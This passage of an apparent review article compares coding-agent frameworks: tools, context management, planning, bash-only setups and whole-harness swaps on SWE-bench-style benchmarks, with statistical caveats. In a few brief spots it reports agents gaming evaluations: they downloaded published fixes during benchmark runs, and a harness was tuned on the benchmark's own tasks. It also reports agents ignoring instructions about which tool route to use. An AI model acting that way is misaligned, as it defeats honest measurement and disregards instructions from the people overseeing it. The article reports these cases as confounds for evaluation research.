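| Edit tool | No syntax check | 15.0% |
| Edit tool | Removed | 10.3% |
| Search tool | Removed | 15.7% |
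| Search tool | Shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer | Shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer | Shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| History | Keeps all outputs in full instead of the last five | 15.0% |

Removing the edit tool hurt performance the most. Without it, the model had to overwrite whole files or make silent edits with commands such as `sed`. The tool also checked the syntax of each edit. If an edit introduced an error, such as wrong indentation, the framework discarded it and showed the model the error and the code before and after the edit.

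GPT-4 Turbo often needed this help. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of its runs contained at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of this drop probably occurs because difficult edits are more likely to fail, so the drop doesn't show that one failure causes the next.

The search tool that displayed matches one at a time was worse than no search tool. The model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget and context window. The budget may also explain why keeping the full history lowered the solve rate, because longer prompts cost more, so the budget covers fewer steps.

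A difference of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so noise could explain the smaller differences in the table. Noise is much less likely to explain why the model solved 23 fewer tasks without the edit tool.

Newer models can score highly without any of these tools. With only bash, mini-SWE-agent solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, according to a copy of its project page on GitHub. This doesn't show that the tools have stopped helping, because the 2024 tests used a different set of 300 tasks and much weaker models.

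*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026) describes how a developer rebuilt a framework with only bash and an image viewer as its tools. The developer had previously recommended separate file tools, because a careless shell command can flood the context window or corrupt an edit. The new version performed at least as well as one with separate tools, though the article gives no figures. Some of the protections that came with the separate tools moved elsewhere in the framework, which still cut long outputs and reported to the model whether each command had failed or timed out.

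### One loop with replaceable parts

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of tests with newer models. They built a framework, kept its loop fixed, and varied its context management, planning and tools. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion). Each model attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

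Each model ran each benchmark in 22 settings. Twenty of these combined five ways of managing the history with four context window sizes. The other two removed planning or replaced the special tools with bash. With four models and two benchmarks, there were 176 combinations in total.

After five identical tool calls in a row, the framework reminded the model to change its approach, and after eight identical failures it ended the run. Because this feature stayed the same throughout, the results don't show how much it helped.

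Each setting had only one run per task. On Terminal-Bench, where one task is worth 1.1 percentage points, small differences between settings mean very little.

### Running out of context window

The simplest of the five strategies did nothing to manage the history, so a run failed when its history no longer fit in the window. Another replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders, and a third did the same but stored the originals so that the model could retrieve them. A fourth had the model summarise older history. The last combined these methods, removing old outputs once the history filled 60% of the usable window and writing a summary only if the history still took up 85%.

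The benefit of managing the history at all depended heavily on the size of the window. These are the average gains over doing nothing, in percentage points:

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32k tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64k tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96k tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128k tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Without context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32k window and 8.7% overflowed a 128k window. None overflowed either window with any of the four active strategies. At 32k, agents solved about 45 more tasks for every 100 overflows prevented. The other runs that would have overflowed stayed within the window but still failed.

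Fan and colleagues also had a language model label each step by its purpose, such as finding the bug, fixing it or checking the fix. In a 32k context window without context management, the median SWE-bench run lasted only 20 to 30 steps, depending on the model, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the bug. Context management extended the median to between 50 and 180 steps. At the same point in a run, though, the agents did much the same kinds of work with or without it. Context management seems to change behaviour mainly by letting the agent reach the later stages.

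The four active strategies had similar solve rates but different costs. The combined strategy was the cheapest on average at every window size, because removing old outputs often made a summary unnecessary. For the largest Nemotron model, good context management could also replace a larger window. The model solved 58.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at $1.25 each with summaries in a 32k window, compared with 59.8% at $2.08 each with a 128k window and no context management.

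Letting models retrieve removed outputs made almost no difference. No model used the option in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, and compared with simple removal, it lowered the solve rate by an average of 0.36 points. Either the models rarely needed the missing text, or they didn't notice when they needed it.

### Shortening old results and interrupting stalled work

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a framework called Yuj. The control version showed the model the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The other version shortened old tool results, responded when work stalled, and guarded against some predictable problems with commands.

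The framework began shortening tool results when the prompt filled half the context window. It left the four newest results complete and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the limit on a result's length each time its age doubled. It didn't change the model's own messages or require any model to write a summary.

The framework checked for signs of stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. When it found one, it sent the model a message to try something else. In one Django task, the model repeated an earlier tool call without having changed any code, and the framework sent it a message to stop repeating itself. Later in the same run, the framework cut an old result from 26,684 characters to 512.

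Lewis ran both versions once per task with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. The numbers of completely solved tasks were:

| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Full history | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
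| FeatureBench, 183 tasks | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
| | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

In the smallest window, the modified version solved 34 tasks that the control did not, while the reverse was true of five. By shortening the history, the modified version recovered about half of what the control lost by having a small window (29 of 59 tasks). Both versions did better with larger windows, and on SWE-bench Verified the gap between them disappeared in the largest.

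The same settings also helped three other models in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, though Nemotron's gain in solved tasks was not statistically significant.

Much of the benefit came from the agent being able to keep working. In the smallest window, the modified version took 6,517 steps across the 169 tasks, compared with 3,280 for the control, and used 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 37.8 million. It solved more tasks but used more prompt tokens for each one solved, about 1.1 million compared with 0.9 million.

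Lewis always switched on the messages about stalled work together with the shortening, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The near-tie in the widest window suggests the messages added little to the solve rate when there was enough room, although they may have helped more in small windows. The SWE-Bench Pro result probably overstates the benefit for typical tasks, since Lewis selected tasks that required a lot of reading.

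FeatureBench is a partial exception to the pattern. Even in the widest window, the modified version passed an average of 30.7% of the required tests per task, compared with 23.9%. But both versions completely solved the same number of tasks, and the two runs used code from different stages of the framework's development.

A window of 20,480 tokens is tiny by current standards. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes a test with Claude Opus 5.5 in which Claude Code let the context grow to 277,000 tokens without shortening it. With a setting that allows a million tokens, the context reached 688,000, and the session cost 53% more for the same answers. CTXAgent, a framework in which the model decides when to compress its history, stayed below 80,000 tokens on the same kind of session. When the window is this large, context management may affect cost more than results.

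### Plans that lengthen some runs and shorten others

For the tests of planning and tools, Fan and colleagues used a 128k window and the combined strategy, so few runs were short of room. These are the solve rates and costs per task on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Planning and all tools | No planning | Bash instead of special tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
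| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

When planning was on, the framework prompted the model to write a plan before its first action. The model could update the plan with a dedicated tool, and the framework added the current version to every later prompt.

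Planning nearly doubled the solve rate of the smallest model. It also raised that model's median run length from five steps to 40 and cut the share of runs that ended without an edit from 68.6% to 27.8%. The plan apparently kept the model working long enough to attempt a repair.

For Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral, planning shortened the runs and cut the cost by about 30%, with no significant change in the solve rate. Most of the steps they saved were checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that the plan helped these models stop at a better time. (Fewer checks could also mean that more mistakes get through, but any such effect on the solve rate was too small to detect.)

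Nemotron-3 120B fits neither description well. Planning raised its cost on SWE-bench and lowered it on Terminal-Bench, but didn't clearly improve its solve rate on either. If the researchers had tested only this model, they might have concluded that planning hardly matters.

### Special tools or only bash

The standard version of the framework had separate tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files, a tool for fetching web pages, and bash. The other version had only bash for these tasks.

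Nemotron-3 30B did badly with only bash, partly because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run shortened from 71 steps to 15. The low score is therefore better evidence of how poorly the model adapted to the interface than of whether it could have solved the tasks.

Nemotron-3 550B solved more SWE-bench tasks with only bash, at less than half the cost. The median size of a run's largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54, and the model returned to files it had already edited 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. A shell command can combine several operations that would each need a separate call to a special tool, so the model needed fewer steps.

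The better interface can depend on the task. Without the special tools, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 23.2 points lower on SWE-bench and 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, although the gain was not statistically significant. On SWE-bench, 32.8% of its bash-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. On Terminal-Bench, it mostly used bash even when it had all the tools, so it depended less on the special ones.

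The bash-only version also removed two safeguards: a rule that the model must read a file before changing it, and an automatic check for errors after an edit, similar to the one in the original SWE-agent. Nemotron-3 550B improved without the check, so it can't have been essential for that model. The check may still have helped a little, and other advantages of bash may have outweighed its loss.

### Tool catalogues and command lines

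An agent can also get tools from outside the framework. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets a service publish a catalogue of operations for models to call. GitHub's catalogue has 44 tools for handling issues, branches and the like. An agent can do the same work through GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, which already appears in the model's training data.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared these two routes across seven frameworks and five models. In every run, the agent had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. The researchers inspected the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

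The researchers couldn't tell which route used fewer input tokens. In the 13 cases where the same model completed the task both ways in the same framework, the catalogue used 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. When the researchers repeated identical configurations, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and variation of that size could explain nine of the 13 ratios. Each route failed in three of 19 runs.

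The frameworks differed much more clearly, mostly in how much text they sent the models. The median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal framework without MCP support, and 288,808 in Qwen Code, about 20 times as many. Output varied by a factor of only 1.7. Even without the GitHub catalogue, Claude Code's first request contained about 22,000 tokens, more than pi typically used for the whole task.

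Not every framework ran every model, so the medians partly reflect which models each one used. Qwen3.6-27B allows a fairer comparison because this small model completed the task in all seven frameworks, though not on every attempt. Its completed runs ranged from 17,416 tokens in a framework called Tau to 2.4 million in Codex with the GitHub catalogue. This 139-fold difference reflects both the framework and the catalogue. With only the command line, the completed run that used the most tokens was in Qwen Code, at 306,490, or 17.6 times as many as in Tau.

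The way a framework delivers the catalogue may also matter. Four of the frameworks sent all 44 descriptions with every request. Hermes sent seven tool descriptions in total, including two for tools that let the model look up and call the rest. Completed runs with the catalogue used a median of 70,836 tokens in Hermes and 216,986 in the other four. But Hermes was the only framework that worked this way, so its other features could explain the difference.

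A preliminary test showed how hard it is to control which tools an agent uses. The researchers attached the GitHub catalogue in 21 runs, but agents used only its tools in six and only the shell in another six. Telling the agents which route to use made little difference. Removing the login details for the shell's GitHub program worked much better, though in a few runs agents still mixed the two routes or ignored the catalogue.

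The study's biggest limitation is that it used only one task, for which a good command-line program already existed. A catalogue might be more useful for a service without such a program. A large framework might also be worth its overhead on open-ended work, where an agent needs more of its features.

### Specifications and checks

The feedback in SWE-agent was about whether the model's code had valid syntax. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) tested feedback about whether a program did what the customer had asked for.

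The task was to build a service that handles product searches and orders. All the agents ran in Codex at low reasoning effort and received a detailed description of the service. Half also received formal specifications with examples, plus tools for checking their programs against both while they worked. Jain then ran 178 acceptance tests that none of the agents had seen, and counted a program as a success only if it passed all of them.

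GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in three of ten runs without the additions and in all ten with them. A gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, succeeded in all ten runs either way, but the additions raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and its average time from about seven minutes to 20.

Luna's rejected programs were mostly close to correct. They still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment written by an AI agent. One typical mistake was to report an error when creating an order took too long, instead of accepting the request and returning a link for checking on it later. Another was to add an unexpected header to a message. Details like these are easy to get wrong, but checking the program against the specification can reveal the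 mistakes immediately.

The specifications probably added nothing essential to the original description, since Sol succeeded without them every time. They may have helped Luna by making the requirements more explicit, or the checks may have helped by exposing its mistakes. Jain always added both together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

With the additions, Luna cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without them. For this task, a team could get the same reliability more cheaply by improving the framework than by paying for the better model, not counting the work of writing the specifications and setting up the checks.

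### When the framework makes the most difference

The largest gains in these experiments came when the model lacked something it needed to finish the task. With a small context window, the model lacked room. Nemotron-3 30B lacked the skill to work with only a shell, and Luna lacked clear enough information about what its program should do or where it had gone wrong.

The evidence about room in the context window is the strongest. Fan and colleagues and Lewis both tested the same models with different window sizes, and context management helped less as the windows grew. The evidence about skill is weaker because it mostly comes from comparing different models, which also differ in training. The evidence about information comes from only one task, and Sol could not improve on it because it already succeeded ten times out of ten. The specifications and checks might have helped Sol too on a harder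 task.

An article by Anthropic describes how this boundary can move as models improve. Its author built a framework in which one agent wrote an application and another tested it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the tester found important problems throughout the work. With Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary for many tasks but still helped with the hardest parts. An earlier version of the framework regularly restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fresh context, because the model tended to finish too early when it approached what it treated as its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the author removed the restarts. These are one developer's observations from a few projects, but they are consistent with the controlled results.

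A model can still fail a task after the framework supplies what was missing. On FeatureBench, the extra room in Lewis's experiment raised the average share of required tests passed from 10.5% to 19.6%, but the small Qwen model completely solved only one more task. It probably couldn't have finished most of the tasks in any framework.

Cost follows a different pattern. A framework can make a run much more expensive even when the model needs no help, as Jain's checks did for Sol. Extra tools can also hinder a model that works well without them. Nemotron-3 550B, which had plenty of room and handled the shell well, solved more SWE-bench tasks after Fan and colleagues removed its special tools.

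## Experiments that swap the whole framework

Users choose between complete products such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and rarely change a single tool or instruction within one. Several research teams have run the same model in different frameworks and reported gaps in solve rate ranging from zero to more than 27 points.

### The largest gaps

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested seven general-purpose frameworks, which can do office work and browse the web as well as write code. The benchmark has 350 real GitHub issues in eight programming languages. Each framework ran with three models, and each pairing attempted every task three times. These are the average solve rates, with the cost of one pass through the benchmark:

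| Framework | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 73.1%, $389 | 62.8%, $104 | 81.7%, $36 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2%, $338 | 60.9%, $87 | 79.8%, $50 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7%, $391 | 58.3%, $69 | 76.1%, $99 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1%, $513 | 56.8%, $91 | 76.5%, $41 |
| nanobot | 68.7%, $525 | 52.5%, $175 | 79.6%, $78 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7%, $190 | 45.1%, $49 | 74.9%, $13 |
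| GenericAgent | 62.9%, $86 | 38.5%, $39 | 71.5%, $12 |

Hermes did best and GenericAgent did worst with every model. The gap between them was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, and 10.2 points for each of the other two. With three attempts at each of 350 tasks, these gaps are too large to be noise. Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that an earlier version of the study, covering five frameworks, had a gap of 27.4 points for one model.

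Much of the gap is due to GenericAgent, which its developers designed to save tokens. With GLM 5.1, it cost less than a quarter as much as Hermes. Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that a model rewrote using feedback from the benchmark's own tasks, so its scores aren't a fair test. Among the other five frameworks, the gaps were 4.4 points for GLM 5.1, 10.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

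### Faulty connections to the benchmark

To run on a benchmark, a framework needs an adapter, a program that passes it the task and collects its solution. When Zheng and colleagues connected OpenClaw through a minimal adapter, it solved 19.3% of the tasks with GLM 5.1. With a full adapter, it solved 71.2%. (In the earlier version of the study, these figures were 19.1% and 73.4%.)

With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a patch. For the bug in the invented web shop, a correct patch would look like this:

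```
--- a/pricing.py
+++ b/pricing.py
@@ -11,4 +11,4 @@
 def shipping(total):
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
```

The numbers between the @ signs mean the patch starts at line 11 and covers four lines in both the old and the new version. If the model writes a 5 instead of a 4, the patch won't apply, even though the fix is correct.

GLM 5.1's patches failed to apply on 69.1% of the tasks. About 62% of the patches that did apply were correct, so the model could probably already fix most of the bugs. The full adapter, which lets the model edit the files and then creates the patch for it, cut these failures to below 1.5%.

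All seven frameworks in the table used the full adapter, so this fault can't explain the gaps there. But smaller faults can easily go unnoticed. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time an agent uses it. The download fails on a benchmark without internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without this step, OpenCode's success rate on the hardest tasks was 11 percentage points lower with one small Qwen model, though only 45 tasks were involved. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two frameworks had agents and the grading program use different copies of Node, which runs JavaScript programs. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component for its own copy and the grading program then crashed.

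Other faults raise scores. In early tests with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their tasks still contained later versions of the code, including the fix. When they removed these versions, OpenClaw's score with Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points. If only one of two frameworks makes such answers easy to find, that framework will look better at programming than it is.

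### How much a rerun changes

Most framework comparisons do not include reruns of an unchanged configuration to measure the noise. Liu and Han of Shandong University focused their study on these reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access, on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had estimated would take at least an hour. Four of the models also attempted the benchmark's easier tasks, of which the researchers could score 445.

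Rerunning an unchanged configuration changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks (the median over 22 pairs of runs). Switching frameworks also changed 13%, while switching models within the same framework changed 26%. Solve rates moved much less, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

No framework seemed to have its own set of tasks that it reliably solved. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, exactly one of two frameworks solved the same task in each of the two runs. The same framework solved it both times in five of these cases, and the other seven had a different one succeed in each run.

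The agents also changed mostly the same files. Liu and Han scored the overlap between the files that two runs had edited, where 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 for a different framework and 0.74 for a different model. The averages are close partly because most of the fixes involve only one file. They still suggest that agents whose trajectories show different ways of reading and editing often change the same files.

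Small task sets add another kind of uncertainty. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured solve rate and the true one. For a solve rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 tasks and a solve rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The usual 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 36% to 64%.

Comparing two frameworks on the same tasks is more precise, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If two frameworks disagree on 13% of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their solve rates is √(0.13/50), or about 5 percentage points.

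Even so, 45 tasks are too few to detect most realistic differences. Two runs disagree on about six of them. If the frameworks were equally good, each of these six tasks would be like a coin toss, and all six would favour the same framework about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). A six-to-nil split, which is a lead of 13 points, would therefore only just be statistically significant, and a five-to-one split would be far from significant. With 445 tasks, a true difference of about 5 points would be detected four times out of five.

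A single run can be misleading even with a larger task set. When Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three frameworks scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Finding no difference and showing that there is none

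Several studies found no significant gap but were too small to rule one out. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Solve rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between frameworks. The largest gap was with MiniMax M2.5, which solved 38% of the tasks in Goose and 46% in OpenCode. The 95% interval for that gap ran from 0 to 18 points in OpenCode's favor. The experiment also gave the frameworks largely the same system prompt, which removed one of their usual differences.

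METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test in February 2026 because critics had suggested that its own simple frameworks made models look weaker than they were. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own frameworks. One of these is a plain loop, and the other, Triframe, has several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals.

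METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result for many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. A large advantage for the commercial products is therefore unlikely, but these percentages don't measure the size of the true difference.

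*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 tasks from private company code and recent programming contests. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and both also ran in deepagents, an open-source framework for models from any company. Each configuration attempted most tasks twice. Compared with deepagents, the Claude Agent SDK did 1.25 points worse with Opus, and Codex did 1.25 points better with GPT-5.5. But the 95% interval for the Opus difference runs from −10.0 to +7.5, so the results are compatible with a substantial advantage for either framework. Arjmandi states that they don't establish equivalence.

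To show that two frameworks are practically equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 5 points. They then check whether the whole interval, conventionally the 90% one, lies inside that margin. Liu and Han's larger task set allows this for some comparisons. The table shows the first framework's lead in points, with the 90% interval:

| Model | Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code over OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent over OpenCode |
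|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Eight of the 12 intervals lie within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. This is good evidence that, on this kind of task, a large commercial framework and one with a single tool perform about equally well on average, but it doesn't prove that they do so for every model. Liu and Han changed their margin from 10 points to 5 after seeing some of the results, but readers can apply their own margin to the intervals.

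*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found little difference between frameworks, on a harder benchmark. It compared three pairs of frameworks on each of two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and only one of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, of 1.7 points. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the framework 0.3%. A wider range of models would raise the model's share.

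Zheng and colleagues found much larger gaps, but their findings are consistent with these results. Both they and Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With this model, the best and worst of the seven general-purpose frameworks in Zheng and colleagues' study were 10.2 points apart, while the intervals for Liu and Han's three coding frameworks rule out a gap of more than 3.2 points on the larger task set. The tasks also differ, but the simplest explanation is that popular coding frameworks have all become good enough at this work, and some general-purpose ones haven't.

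### Exceptions that depend on the model or the task

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other frameworks, a gap well beyond noise. The likely cause is a 32,000-token limit on a single reply. In 34 attempts, the model reached this limit in the middle of its reasoning and OpenCode ended the run. All but one of these attempts failed, and most left the code unchanged. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue, and almost all of those runs went on.

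Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. They raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the 73 tasks where a run had ended at the limit, and successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the message Claude Code uses to make the model continue, which produced no detectable improvement. The limit probably causes part of the deficit, but they haven't shown that it causes all of it.

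OpenCode's disadvantage doesn't carry over to other models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the 445 easier tasks, the two were less than 2 points apart. The lead on the hard tasks may be real, but it is the largest gap in 21 comparisons, and the largest gap tends to overstate the true effect.

Task type may also matter within a single study. Arjmandi's near-zero average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's framework did 9.0 points worse than deepagents on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel out:

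61/80 × (−9.0) + 19/80 × 23.7 ≈ −1.25

If Arjmandi had used equal numbers of both kinds, Anthropic's framework would have come out about 7 points ahead.

Randomly reassigning the task labels produced a contrast this strong only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this way of splitting the tasks after seeing the results, and 23.7 points on 19 tasks is a difference of only four or five tasks. GPT-5.5 showed no such reversal. It solved every contest task in both frameworks and did 1.6 points better in Codex on company code. The Opus pattern is worth testing in another experiment, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's framework suits contest problems.

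The task selection makes these results harder to generalise. Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks with Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its own company's framework, and their results differed on 24. The final set of 80 tasks included all 24, which raised their share from 9% to 30%.

On some kinds of work, one framework also seems to win more consistently. *GameLogicBench* (2026) has agents program the rules of video games and lets them launch the game engine to check their work. Every model in its framework comparison had its highest solve rate in Claude Code. By contrast, Liu and Han found no difference on spreadsheet editing with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the intervals exclude a gap of more than 2 points. On data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

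### Time and token limits

A benchmark's time limit can favour one framework over another. Arjmandi limited each run to 20 minutes, and with Opus 4.8 this interrupted 32 of 160 runs in deepagents but only one in Anthropic's framework. The grading program still tested whatever code the interrupted runs had produced, and 11 of the 32 in deepagents passed. The original plan was to count interrupted runs as failures, which would have put Anthropic's framework about 5.6 points ahead of deepagents instead of 1.25 points behind.

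Someone who leaves an agent running overnight might prefer the first rule, while someone waiting for an answer has more reason to prefer the second.

In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three frameworks Liu and Han tested each solved between 82.7% and 82.9% of the 445 tasks. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores, counting every attempt that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Frameworks ranked higher when the model wrote less text in them. The recalculation doesn't show how the agents would have behaved under a real limit, because they had no limit to adapt to during the run.

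METR checked whether its token limit had lowered Claude Code's score. It had allowed Opus 4.5 to use 8 million tokens per task in both frameworks, and the score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near the limit. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the result.

The context window is another limit. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten the history, and 11 of its 45 runs on the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B overflowed the 131,000-token window. But the other two frameworks solved only three of those 11 tasks between them. Lewis found large gains from shortening the history, but mostly with much smaller windows.

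### Whether stronger models depend less on the framework

In late 2026, Ramp, a company that sells business software, published results for models in their developers' own frameworks and in a generic one that offers only a shell. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the differences with each model's score on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These are the three largest and three smallest losses among the 13 models:

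| Model | Ability index | Own framework | Shell only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less in the generic framework. Across all 13 models, the index accounted for about 30% of the variation in these losses, and a trend this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). Although Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, one lost less than a point and the other nearly ten.

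The companies' frameworks also differ. With only a shell, both Claude models in the table did about as well or better, while both GPT models lost 9.8 points. The difference could come from the models' strength, the quality of each company's framework, or how each company trains its models.

Comparing models from one company avoids part of this problem. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, using both Codex and the terminal-only Terminus 2. The largest model scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus 2, a gap of 4.2 points. The gap was 12.4 points for the mini version and 14.7 for nano, the smallest. With this many tasks, the two larger gaps are unlikely to be noise.

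GPT-5, an older model, had a gap of 25 points in the same comparison. But when METR tested GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, it found no advantage for Codex. METR used different tasks as well as a different alternative to Codex. A model that does better in its company's framework than in a bare terminal won't necessarily do better there than in every other general framework.

Weaker models don't always benefit from a more elaborate framework either. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, solved 32.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and 39.5% in mini-SWE-agent, according to *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026). A small model may struggle with Claude Code's long instructions and many tools. In the experiments on individual tools, by contrast, Nemotron-3 30B kept calling tools that the shell-only framework didn't offer.

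The evidence better fits a broader version of the idea, in which weaker models are more sensitive to the framework but not always in the same direction. Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model in Zheng and colleagues' study, also had by far the largest gap between frameworks. A strong model can more easily work around a missing tool or an awkward interface. However, sensitivity doesn't fall steadily as models get stronger. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had equal gaps even though their average solve rates differed by about 9 points.

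The gaps for Claude Opus 5.5 are small only partly because the model solved 93% to 95% of Liu and Han's easier tasks in all three frameworks, which left little room for differences. It also solved nearly the same number of the 45 hard tasks in each framework (36 to 38).

### Larger differences in cost

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This is probably a large overestimate, because Goose's reported token count seems too low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, that count works out to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of Goose's 18 steps. Mini-SWE-agent has the shortest fixed text in Liu and Han's study, and that text alone takes up about 800 tokens per request before any history.

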